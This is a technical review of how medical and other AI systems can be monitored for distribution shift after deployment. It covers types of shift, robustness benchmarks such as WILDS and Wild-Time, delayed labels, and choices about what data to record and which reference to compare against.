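# Detecting Distribution Shift After Deployment: Monitoring Methods for Medical and Other AI Systems

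## How data change after a medical AI system is deployed

A medical AI system takes data about a patient, such as a photograph of the eye or a set of blood results, and returns a prediction, often a risk between 0 and 1. Before release, the manufacturer checks these predictions on cases with known answers. After release, the system receives data from other patients, in other clinics and in later years. Distribution shift is a difference between the data the manufacturer used to validate the system and the data it now receives. Monitoring for distribution shift means comparing the two repeatedly during use, so that someone notices a change before it does much harm.

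A medical AI system's performance can fall even if its software doesn't change. Some medical products run a fixed model. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* gives IDx-DR, a device that screens photographs of the retina, as an example of such a "locked" algorithm. A fixed model will give the same photograph the same answer next year, but if it makes more mistakes on blurred photographs than on sharp ones, and a clinic begins to send more blurred ones, its overall error rate will rise.

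*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, is an early account of dataset shift for clinicians. Its main example is a model from the software company Epic Systems that the University of Michigan Hospital used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it was raising false alerts. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

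The letter uses "dataset shift" only for a mismatch that makes a system underperform. "Distribution shift" is a broader term. As Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) point out in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a shift does not necessarily worsen performance. A harmful shift is one that worsens a stated measure of performance.

### Ordinary causes

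Most causes of data change after deployment are mundane. Finlayson and colleagues group them into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour, and their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a published case for nearly every one. One model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays depended heavily on the make and model of the scanner. When researchers compared patients matched on such variables, its diagnostic performance dropped significantly. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, because the two programs recorded the same measurements in slightly different ways.

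Changes in coding rules can shift the data even when the patients stay the same. In insurance claims for more than 18 million adults, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20% around the switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. After the US introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, while reported mortality among these patients fell. The most likely explanation is that hospitals had begun to give the code to milder cases.

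Data also change when different patients arrive or doctors treat them differently. CC-Cruiser, a cataract system, scored above 98% accuracy in a pilot study but below 89% in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. After a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms ask for tests. The spread of statins made older models of cardiovascular risk inaccurate over years. Such a gradual change is much harder to spot than a software switch with a known date. These cases from the supplement illustrate the range of causes but don't establish how common each one is.

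### Types of shift

Let X be the input, such as a retinal photograph, and Y the correct answer, diseased or healthy. P is the distribution of the reference data, which represent normal conditions and usually come from clinical validation or an early period of local use. Q is the distribution of the live data, the inputs the deployed system now receives. Distribution shift means P ≠ Q. P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of each input given the answer.

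Covariate shift changes the inputs and leaves the relation between input and answer alone:

P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X).

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, while the diagnostic logic, P(Y|X), stays the same. Performance can still suffer because the model only approximates P(Y|X), and the approximation tends to be worst for the kinds of patient that were scarce in training.

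Label shift changes how common each answer is, while cases of each kind look the same as before:

P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y).

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays through the autumn and then 5% in one week of January. An outbreak would explain the increase. More people have pneumonia, but the disease presents the same way, so this is label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not. P(Y|X) changes too, because a cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in August. Covariate shift requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed, so the two kinds of shift cannot both hold in most real situations, though the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes an exception where the input fully determines the label.

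Whether to expect covariate shift or label shift depends on whether the image determines the label or the disease produces the image. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) offer a simple test, which asks whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would stay the same because the disease produces the image, so label shift is a natural suspicion. But a radiologist's outline of a tumour would change, because the radiologist draws it from the image.

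Concept shift changes the relation itself:

P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X).

New clinical guidelines can cause concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), by attaching a different diagnosis to the same findings. New treatments can also cause it. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained on patients before vaccination to predict death from COVID-19. After mass vaccination, it would dangerously overestimate the risk for patients whose images look the same. Label shift, a change in how often each outcome occurs, also alters P(Y|X), but writers usually reserve "concept shift" for changes in criteria, treatment or disease. Guan and colleagues define concept shift with P(X) held constant. Under that definition, comparing inputs cannot detect it, however many cases one collects.

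A subgroup shift is a change in the mixture. Suppose the reference data contain several kinds of case g, such as good and poor images. Then

P(X) = Σ P(g) P(X|g) and Q(X) = Σ Q(g) P(X|g), with P(g) ≠ Q(g).

The mix of cases can change after deployment while each kind of case looks the same as before. Koch and colleagues describe a retinal screening system that its manufacturer validates on many sites and populations. The system is then used mainly in hospitals with poorer cameras, or in a district where one ethnic group predominates. They found in real retinal data that performance can differ sharply between such groups. Formally, they require that every live image could have come from the validation distribution P, even though the live distribution Q differs from P.

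A subgroup shift differs from the arrival of out-of-distribution cases, which are single inputs unlike anything in the reference data. If the validation set excluded photographs too poor for a human to read, an unreadable photograph is out of distribution, and software that inspects one image at a time might detect it. But if a clinic sent only photographs that were poor but readable, no single one would look unusual, and only a comparison of whole samples could detect the change.

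The types of shift overlap. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count both subgroup changes and scanner changes as covariate shift, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also lists scanners among the causes of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues classify scanner changes separately as "acquisition shift", because an image is an imperfect measurement of the underlying anatomy. The distinction matters in practice because a new camera might render healthy vessels darker. A photograph that used to indicate disease may then indicate health, which is a change in P(Y|X) and not only in P(X). The Michigan case also mixes types, since both the patients and the meaning of a fever changed.

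### Why correct answers arrive late

A label is the correct answer for a case, such as a biopsy result, a specialist's grading, or whether the patient died within 30 days of admission. Routine care does not promptly supply a label for every patient. If it did, monitoring would mostly consist of counting errors. Complete labels for a 30-day mortality model are not available until 30 days after admission, and each specialist grading costs money.

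Labels are also available for only some patients. In an example from Castro and colleagues, doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it already looks suspicious. Similarly, in screening, a specialist soon confirms or rejects the finding when the system flags a patient, but when the system wrongly clears one, the mistake may not surface until the next examination, if at all. The early labels can therefore show how many flags were right, but not how many diseased patients the system missed. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, accordingly recommends monitoring substitutes such as the distribution of predicted risks and the statistics of the inputs, with periodic checks on newly collected patient data.

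### Measures of performance and of monitoring

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the system flags a patient. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An algorithm for predicting rheumatoid arthritis outcomes, which Finlayson and colleagues cite in their supplement, had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

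Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 0.8, about 80% should turn out to have the disease. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting disease as 1 and health as 0. A lower score is better, but it has to be compared with a baseline. If 5% of patients are diseased, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0.05 scores 0.0475, even though it can't tell diseased patients from healthy ones.

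A pure label shift worsens a model's calibration but leaves its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC unchanged. Those three measures treat diseased and healthy patients separately, and Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift a fixed model's outputs for each group keep the same distribution. Guan and colleagues describe a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, in use at another where 20% do. If label shift is the only difference, the odds of sepsis for every patient rise by a factor of 2.25, and a predicted risk of 0.50 should have been 0.69. Guan and colleagues also cite a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury, in which the ranking of patients stayed stable while calibration degraded.

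Some performance measures depend on how common a disease is as well as on how the model behaves. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at a clinical site. The share of abnormal X-rays was 48.4% in the training data and 27.9% at the site. As an illustration, if the first F1 came from data with the training set's 48.4%, and sensitivity and specificity were both 0.835 in both settings, F1 would still fall to about 0.74. On those assumptions, the lower share of abnormal X-rays would account for about half of the decline.

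Most monitors compare a reference sample with a live sample and compute a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. With enough cases, even a trivial shift produces a small p-value. The false alarm rate is the share of checks that raise an alarm when nothing has changed. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 has a false alarm rate of about 5%, or roughly a dozen false alarms a year if it runs every working day. The detection rate, or power, is the share of real shifts of a given kind and size that the monitor flags. For a monitor that runs continuously, the delay before it detects a shift also matters. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the aim of good design as making that delay as short as possible while keeping false alarms under a set limit.

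### An invented screening service

In an invented example with round numbers, a clinic photographs the retinas of 40 patients a day to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The disease affects 5% of these patients, or two a day. The AI system's sensitivity is 0.90 on good images and 0.70 on poor ones, and the disease is equally common among patients with good and poor images. At the start, 10% of images are poor, so overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.88.

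Then the share of poor images rises, perhaps because a camera is ageing or a new operator has joined, while the model stays the same. A year of 250 working days includes 10,000 examinations and 500 diseased patients.

| Share of poor images | Poor images per day | Overall sensitivity | Diseased patients missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference) | 4 | 0.88 | 60 |
| 15% | 6 | 0.87 | 65 |
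| 50% | 20 | 0.80 | 100 |

This is a subgroup shift because poor images were present from the beginning. The rise to 50% causes 40 missed patients a year. The rise to 15% is also a shift, but it causes five a year, which a clinic might reasonably accept.

### Three questions for a monitor

Checking whether the data have changed requires only the model's inputs. In the hypothetical service, anyone recording image quality would notice within days if the number of poor images jumped from 4 a day to 20, but a rise from 4 to 6 would take longer to distinguish from chance.

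A monitor can also check whether the change affects the system's outputs by comparing its current scores or flags with those it produced on the reference data. This needs no labels either, but it can understate or overstate a problem. When half the images are poor, the service correctly flags 40 diseased patients per 1,000 examinations instead of 44. If the number of false flags stays the same, the total falls by only four per 1,000 despite a serious loss of sensitivity. In Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia example, the flagged share rises fiftyfold, but much of that rise may reflect a real increase in pneumonia.

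Monitoring may instead test whether performance is worse, which is what patients and clinicians care about. This requires labels, or assumptions strong enough to replace them. Even with complete labels, detecting a decline here would be slow. The service examines about 40 diseased patients in a month of 20 working days. On average, it would miss about five of them before the change and eight after it, and a difference of three could easily arise by chance.

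## What robustness benchmarks such as WILDS show before deployment, and what they leave to monitoring

Before release, a manufacturer has labelled data, which will mostly be unavailable for monitoring after deployment. It can train a model on slides from three hospitals, test it on labelled slides from a fourth, and measure how much its accuracy drops. A robustness benchmark is a public set of such tests, with fixed data and scoring so that developers can compare models. The scores measure how well a model performs under shifts that somebody has already found, but not whether a new shift would be noticed.

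*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used robustness benchmark made up of ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice. In many earlier benchmarks, the differences were artificial, such as noise added to photographs or handwritten digits that had been recoloured. Robustness to artificial changes does not always carry over to natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved performance on a standard set of photographs but consistently worsened it on satellite images.

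### Domains and mixtures

Each example in WILDS has an input x, a label y and a domain d, which records where the example came from. A domain may be a hospital, a wildlife camera, a region of the world or the author of a product review. Each domain has its own distribution P_d, and the training and test data are both mixtures of domains:

P_train = Σ q_train(d) P_d and P_test = Σ q_test(d) P_d.

The weight q(d) is the share of domain d. The formula is the same as for a subgroup shift, with domains in place of kinds of case, except that a weight can now be zero.

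In domain generalisation, none of the test domains appear in the training data, as when a model trained on some hospitals is used at another. WILDS typically scores average performance in this setting. In subpopulation shift, also called subgroup shift, every test domain appears in training and only the proportions change. The usual score is then performance on the worst domain. For a measure such as accuracy, this score is a lower bound on overall performance under any mix of the domains, as long as each domain itself stays the same. In the invented screening service, the lower bound on sensitivity is 0.70, the value for poor images.

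Koh and colleagues call a score "in-distribution" when the shift is absent and "out-of-distribution" when it is present. "Out-of-distribution" describes the test set as a whole, and individual images in it may look ordinary.

WILDS includes a dataset only if its shift substantially lowers the performance of standard models and matches a realistic use. The dataset must also offer leverage, meaning that its training data include several domains, with their identities recorded, from which a method could in principle learn to handle the shift. These requirements suit a benchmark for training methods, but they limit what WILDS can show about monitors.

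### Tumour detection at a new hospital

Camelyon17, the main medical dataset in WILDS, consists of 455,954 small patches cut from slide images. The slides show lymph node tissue from patients who may have breast cancer that has spread, and the model must decide whether a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the data for choosing the model's settings, and a fifth the final test data. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before scanning it, and earlier work on similar datasets suggests that differences in staining are the main source of variation between hospitals.

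Models trained in the standard way, by minimising the average error on the training data, correctly classified 93.2% of unused patches from the three training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from the fifth, so the error rate more than quadrupled. Guessing would score about 50%, because half the patches contain tumour.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Accuracy at the fifth hospital varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, even though the data and method stayed the same. The two scores also come from different patches, so part of the gap could reflect harder slides at the fifth hospital.

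Results from a single test hospital are also weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next one, and Koh and colleagues warn developers against tuning their models to that hospital. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a new run of the standard method that shows how much performance can vary between hospitals. The model scored 96.6% on unused patches from its training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals, drops of about 18 and 29 points.

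### Satellite images from later years

In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model assigns each satellite image to one of 62 categories of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Both periods include all five world regions, but far fewer images come from Africa than from the Americas. The score is accuracy in the worst-performing region, so it reflects both the later dates and the uneven regional coverage.

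Koh and colleagues could control for the difficulty of the test images here. They trained one model only on earlier images and another on a mixture that included images from the later period, then tested both on images from the later period. In the worst region, accuracy was 32.3% for the first model and 48.6% for the second. Because both models were tested on the same kind of image, harder images cannot explain the 16.3-point gap.

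Performance differed little between regions on images from the training years, and a clear gap appeared only on images from other years. Similarly, equal performance across a hospital's patient groups at validation may not last, so the hospital has reason to keep recording which group each case belongs to.

A low score in one group can result from noisy data rather than a shift. Koh and colleagues also examined records of police stops in New York, where a model predicted whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training separate models for the worst-served groups did not reduce the differences. They concluded that the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. If noisier data caused a deployed system's performance to decline, retraining it on recent cases would probably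 not help either.

### Results from later methods

Koh and colleagues tried three training methods meant to improve robustness. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. IRM penalises features that would need a different classifier in each domain. Group DRO minimises the error on the worst training domain. None of them beat standard training on Camelyon17 or FMoW. On a set of online comments, Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the overall average of 92.2%.

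Large pretrained models have since done much better. In *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation*, Chi, Gu and colleagues (2024) started from CLIP, an image model pretrained on a very large body of web data. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a smaller network on top of it. That network uses a few unlabelled images from a new domain (16 in their comparison of computing requirements) to adjust how the system processes all later images from that domain. They also collected scores for ARM-BN and MABN, two earlier methods that adapt a smaller network to unlabelled images.

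| Method | Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital | FMoW, accuracy in the worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.3% | 32.3% |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 31.7% |
| IRM | 64.2% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 30.8% |
| ARM-BN | 87.2% | 24.6% |
| MABN | 92.4% | 36.6% |
| CLIP with the method of Chi and colleagues | 96.0% | 46.4% |
| Standard training without the shift | 93.2% | 48.6% |

The 96.0% on Camelyon17 is higher than standard training achieved at familiar hospitals, which suggests that the fifth hospital's slides were not especially hard. The FMoW result is harder to interpret. It is close to the 48.6% in the last row, but that figure comes from a much smaller model, and a CLIP model trained on images from the later period might score higher still. CLIP also dates from 2021, so its pretraining data may already include images from that period.

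ARM-BN gained 17 points on Camelyon17 and lost almost eight on FMoW, so a good result on one shift is weak evidence about another. The adapting methods also require someone to know when a new domain has begun. Chi and colleagues compute their adjustment once per domain and reuse it. If a laboratory changed its stain without telling anyone, the system would keep using the adjustment for the old stain.

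Accuracy can also hide poor calibration. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of eight pretrained models, using patches from one Camelyon17 hospital, and tested it at another, for all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. More training labels generally improved calibration at the new hospital. In a second set of transfers, between datasets that also differed in tissue and in the definition of a positive case, more labels tended to make calibration worse. An AUROC of about 0.85 on the new data separated the two outcomes. Koyun also found that a common remedy, rescaling all of a model's scores by one number fitted at the original site, did harm where the transfer had failed. The preprint tests only one simple kind of classifier, and its calibration rankings changed with the classifier's settings. Still, the results are a reason to measure calibration at an unfamiliar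 site before release.

One likely reason for poor transfer is that image models learn features of the hospital along with those of the disease. Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, compared seven pathology models on Camelyon slides. They used an index of how often an image's nearest neighbours in the model's representation show the same kind of tissue but come from a different hospital. Scores ranged from 0.019 for the weakest model to 0.836 for their own. Because a company was reporting on its own product, the ranking needs independent confirmation, but the other models' scores also varied widely, from 0.019 to 0.806. A monitor that compared features from a low-scoring model would probably detect a new hospital quickly, whether or not the diagnoses had become worse.

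### Change over time

Camelyon17 tests a model on hospitals other than those it was trained on, but it does not test change over time. Among other collections of natural shifts, WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled examples that developers can use in training, and SHIFTS covers weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle movement. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is the closest to monitoring because it organises its data by date. It has five datasets and six tasks, based on school yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and scientific preprint titles.

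Yao and colleagues evaluate models in two ways. In the fixed-split evaluation, a model trains on all the data from before a certain date, and its score is its average or worst result over the later periods. In the data-stream evaluation, developers train the model at each point in time and test it on the next few periods, which resembles a product that its manufacturer updates regularly.

The hospital records come from MIMIC-IV, a public database. Models trained on admissions from 2008 to 2013 predicted outcomes for later ones. The AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.91 on held-out records from the training years and 0.73 on later records, though the second figure varied considerably between runs. Accuracy for readmission within 15 days fell from 73.0% to 61.3%. Yao and colleagues tried 13 methods across the six tasks, and none was consistently more robust than standard training.

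Their version of FMoW shows a much milder decline, from 58.1% to 54.1%. It averages over regions, and its training images run to 2015, immediately before the test period. Both choices probably make the shift look smaller than in WILDS, which reports the score for the worst region and leaves at least three years between training and test images.

Performance did not always decline steadily. Models trained on yearbook portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. A hospital that checked performance only once, several years after installing a system, could miss an earlier period of poor performance.

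Wild-Time still differs greatly from a live data stream. Its MIMIC-IV data give admission dates only as three-year ranges, to protect patients, which leaves two test periods after 2013. These periods are too long to measure whether a monitor responds in days or in months. Yao and colleagues also selected datasets in which performance fell substantially and gradually, and left out sudden shifts such as an overnight software change.

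### What a robustness score leaves open

In Camelyon17, the test hospital is already chosen, the source of each patch is recorded and every label is available, so evaluators only have to calculate the score. A monitor has to decide whether anything has changed, usually from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, credit WILDS and Wild-Time with encouraging research on distribution shifts, but add that practitioners have far more tools for building models than for monitoring their failures.

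A benchmark also tests a model after the shift is complete. Every patch in the final Camelyon17 test comes from the new hospital, whereas a laboratory network might add a hospital that at first supplies 10% of its patches. With the accuracies from WILDS, overall accuracy would then be 0.9 × 93.2% + 0.1 × 70.3% = 90.9%, a fall of only 2.3 points, even though accuracy for the new hospital's patients would already be 22.9 points lower. A good monitor would raise an alarm at this stage, but WILDS can't be used to measure how long that would take because its test set has no order in time.

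For the same reason, it does not show how many false alarms build up when a check runs every day. All the labels in WILDS are also available at once, whereas a hospital may wait weeks for a diagnosis. Even Wild-Time's data stream provides each period's labels as soon as they are needed.

The choice of datasets creates a subtler problem. Because Koh and colleagues wanted shifts that lower performance, they moved several datasets that failed this test to an appendix. One was BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes in which the model had to list the kinds of object present. They found no substantial drop across changes in weather, time or location. Another was a set of Yelp reviews, where many of the shifts between users or over time lowered performance only modestly. (The appendix also holds a genomics dataset that did show a gap, which they left out for other reasons.)

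A monitor that raises an alarm at any detectable difference in the inputs would look excellent on the ten main WILDS datasets, because every official shift in them lowers model performance. On BDD100K, the same monitor would raise an alarm whenever the weather changed, although the model still worked. Strictly, these are not false alarms, because the data have changed, but staff must still investigate them. The main benchmark can measure the ordinary false alarm rate, by comparing two samples from the same hospitals, but it cannot measure how often harmless shifts would trigger alarms.

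Whether a shift is harmless also depends on the task. Earlier studies found that the same changes in weather and location can reduce the performance of models that locate or outline objects in BDD100K scenes. A benchmark finding that a shift is harmless therefore applies only to the model, task and performance measure tested.

A model with a high score can still encounter a shift that the benchmark does not contain. The leverage requirement favours shifts that a model could learn to handle from its training data, but monitoring matters most for shifts that nobody anticipated. Koh and colleagues note that many shifts in medicine are concept shifts, such as when clinicians change a procedure or redefine a condition. They doubt that a benchmark could easily give models enough information to prepare for an abrupt change of this kind. WILDS also leaves out feedback loops, in which a model's predictions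 influence the data it later receives.

Camelyon17 also excludes label shift, because half the patches from every hospital contain tumour. This balance prevents differences in tumour prevalence from distorting comparisons between hospitals, but it also makes a score of 96% a poor guide to performance where tumour is rare. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.96 and half the patches contain tumour, 96% of the model's flags are correct. If only 1% of patches contain tumour, about 20% of its flags are correct, even though the model treats each patch as before.

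### How benchmarks help monitoring

Benchmarks are still useful to someone who will later run a monitor. If one model scores 70% at an unfamiliar hospital and another scores 96%, choosing the second prevents errors that a monitor would at best report after some had occurred. Koh and colleagues also found that models did at least as well on the final shifted test when their settings were chosen using data from an unfamiliar domain rather than a familiar one. A manufacturer with data from several hospitals can do the same by holding out one hospital's data for development decisions and another's for the final score.

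Researchers can also use benchmarks to test monitoring tools on natural shifts with known consequences. Nguyen and colleagues used Camelyon17 to test D3M, their monitor for harmful shifts. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes an auditing tool tested on a modified version of Camelyon17 and on chest X-rays, with models trained on one public collection and evaluated on another from different hospitals. Because the data are labeled, researchers can hide the labels from the tool and then use them to check its output. Natural shifts complement simulated shifts in clinical data. Researchers can set the exact size of a simulated shift, but they have to guess what a real change looks like.

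A more robust model also makes fewer alarms urgent. Suppose a better model loses only two points of accuracy at the new hospital instead of 22.9. If that hospital supplies 10% of the patches, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points instead of 2.3. But the inputs have changed just as much, so a monitor that compares only inputs would raise the same alarm. If a hospital installs a more robust model but keeps the same input monitor, a larger share of its alarms will therefore concern harmless shifts, and staff may begin to ignore the alarms, including the few that matter.

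### What a benchmark for monitors would need

A benchmark for monitors would order its data by time, finely enough to measure detection delays in days. Some data streams would contain a harmful shift, some a harmless one and some none, and the monitor's input would not indicate which. The shifts would begin at different times, and some would be sudden and others gradual. Labels would arrive late, and for some patients they would never arrive.

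Existing datasets could supply much of this. A researcher could present Camelyon17 patches as if they had arrived over several weeks from familiar hospitals, then add a growing share from the fifth hospital and release the labels after a delay. BDD100K could provide weather changes that do not affect how well a model lists the objects in an image. The images and the loss of accuracy would be real, although the order of the images would be artificial.

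Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation of D3M already covers part of the list. It counts alarms on both harmful and harmless changes in hospital records collected over time. But they did not name the hospital dataset when they published, and a shared benchmark needs data that other groups can obtain.

The scoring would also have to count false alarms against a monitor. Suppose that half the images in the hypothetical screening service suddenly become poor. The service would then miss 40 more patients in a year of 250 working days, or 0.16 a day. Monitor A detects the change after 10 working days and raises 12 false alarms a year, while monitor B takes 50 working days and raises one. If the clinic fixes the camera on the day of the alarm, the service misses 1.6 more patients with monitor A and 8 more with monitor B.

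If such a shift happens every year, choosing A means 6.4 fewer missed patients and 11 more investigations a year. If it happens once in five years, avoiding the same 6.4 missed patients takes 55 more investigations. To rank the two monitors, a benchmark would have to specify how often shifts are expected to occur and how many extra investigations are worth doing to avoid one missed patient.

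## Choosing what to record, what to compare it with, and how many cases to collect

Before a hospital runs a statistical test, it has to choose which numbers to record for each case, which reference data to compare them with, and how many live cases to collect for each comparison. These choices can matter more than the test. In the invented screening service, a clinic can detect a jump in poor images from 10% to 50% within a day if it records image quality, but it could need more than ten years if it records only which patients the system flags.

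### What to record

The easiest signals to collect are attributes the hospital already holds, such as the scanner model, the site, the patient's age and which values are missing. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how a team at the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology tools it developed. The team's software raises an alert when a new value appears, such as an unfamiliar scanner model. The number of cases can also reveal a problem. Two tools dropped to zero runs a week because images no longer reached them, for one of them after a change to the text label attached to the scans.

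Detailed attributes are more useful than general ones. Another Mayo tool often but not always failed on images from a new type of CT scanner. The team had also recorded image size and slice thickness, which let them trace the failures to the large images and thin slices that the new scanners often produce.

The log should have separate fields for missing and outdated values. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedLog, a protocol that creates a record each time a medical AI model runs. One MedLog trial covered an intensive care model in Bern that predicts circulatory failure. Among patients who had circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have mistaken the falling score for recovery. Recording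 the age of each test result would also show when a ward had begun to test less often.

Monitoring attributes can't detect changes in anything that wasn't recorded. For example, a camera's model name stays the same as the camera ages. Recording attributes also creates a privacy risk, because age, site and date together may identify a patient. Storing an age group instead of a date of birth reduces this risk.

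Simple image statistics, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, can reveal an ageing camera. They take up a few bytes per image and contain little information about the patient. But they can miss changes that don't alter their averages, such as a new kind of lesion.

A network's internal features can capture changes that nobody anticipated. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used a network that compresses each chest X-ray into 512 numbers. At four bytes per number, a year of 10,000 examinations would fill about 20 megabytes. The numbers come from patients' images, so a hospital should protect them as patient data.

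Detecting a shift usually takes more cases with internal features than with a well-chosen attribute. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that tests on high-dimensional signals require larger samples. Kore and colleagues replaced part of their live sample with male patients and compared a combination of image features and model outputs. With 4,000 images in each group, the p-value fell below 0.05 only when they replaced 40% of the sample. If about half the original patients were men, that change raises the share of men to 70%. A direct comparison of patients' sex would usually detect it with about 93 patients in each group, but only if sex is recorded.

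Features can also pick out individual images with quality problems. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial monitoring platform whose developer employs some of them. The platform flagged 78 of 898 chest X-rays as unusual, and 90% of those had quality problems such as bad positioning. The number flagged means little, because the threshold was set slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores. A threshold set this way would flag nearly a tenth of almost any collection, even if every image had become worse.

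Outputs are easy to record because the system already produces them. Guan and colleagues list several statistics to follow, including the model's confidence and how often it predicts each class. But these statistics may hardly change even when sensitivity falls seriously. If the clinic's system wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, a rise in the share of poor images from 10% to 50% lowers the flagged share only from 13.9% to 13.5%. Detecting that fall would take about 116,000 examinations in each group, or more than 11 years of live data.

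Recording the full risk score rather than only the flag may help, since poor images may lower many scores without moving them across the threshold. When Kore and colleagues simulated changes in patient mix, monitoring the model's 14 output scores alone was nearly as sensitive as monitoring the scores and image features together.

A hospital also has to connect these signals to labels that arrive later. MedLog gives each model run an identifier so that staff can add the outcome weeks afterwards. It can store a reference to an image instead of a copy, and a hospital can keep detailed records for only a sample of cases. Deleting data too early can prevent later analysis. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days. They extracted one site's data after that period, so they could not analyse that site's inputs or outputs.

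### Choosing the reference data

The training set is usually a poor reference for a model's outputs and internal features. The model is fitted to those cases and tends to be more confident on them than on new ones, so a monitor may detect a difference even when the patient population hasn't changed. Developers also often add extra diseased cases to a training set.

The clinical validation set is the natural reference for checking whether the evidence behind a product applies to a particular clinic. But if it remains the reference permanently, a lasting difference between the clinic and the validation set can keep raising the same alarm. Suppose 5% of the validation images were of poor quality, but this clinic has always had 10%. With enough cases, every comparison raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, but staff learn nothing new from it after the first time, and they may not notice when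 the share of poor images rises to 15%.

Using an early period of local use as the reference avoids this problem, but it hides any shift that was present from the first day. If half the clinic's images were poor when it installed the system, sensitivity would be 0.80 from the start instead of 0.88, and a monitor that compares later months with the first would not detect the difference. The clinic can avoid both problems by comparing its first weeks of data with the validation set once, investigating any difference, and then using the local data as its reference. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, similarly suggests that institutions define a baseline for each model when they accept it.

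Some monitors use a moving reference, comparing each month with a recent one. This finds sudden changes but can miss slow ones. Suppose the share of poor images rises by one percentage point a month, from 10% to 50% over 40 months. With 800 examinations a month, comparing neighbouring months would raise an alarm at most about one time in ten, little more than the one in twenty expected by chance if nothing had changed. A fixed reference would show the accumulated change.

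A fixed reference still needs occasional updating, for example after a hospital replaces its scanners. Cook and colleagues update their limits when a tool has performed adequately on the new kind of data. Staff who update the reference merely to stop an alarm could make a harmful shift part of the baseline.

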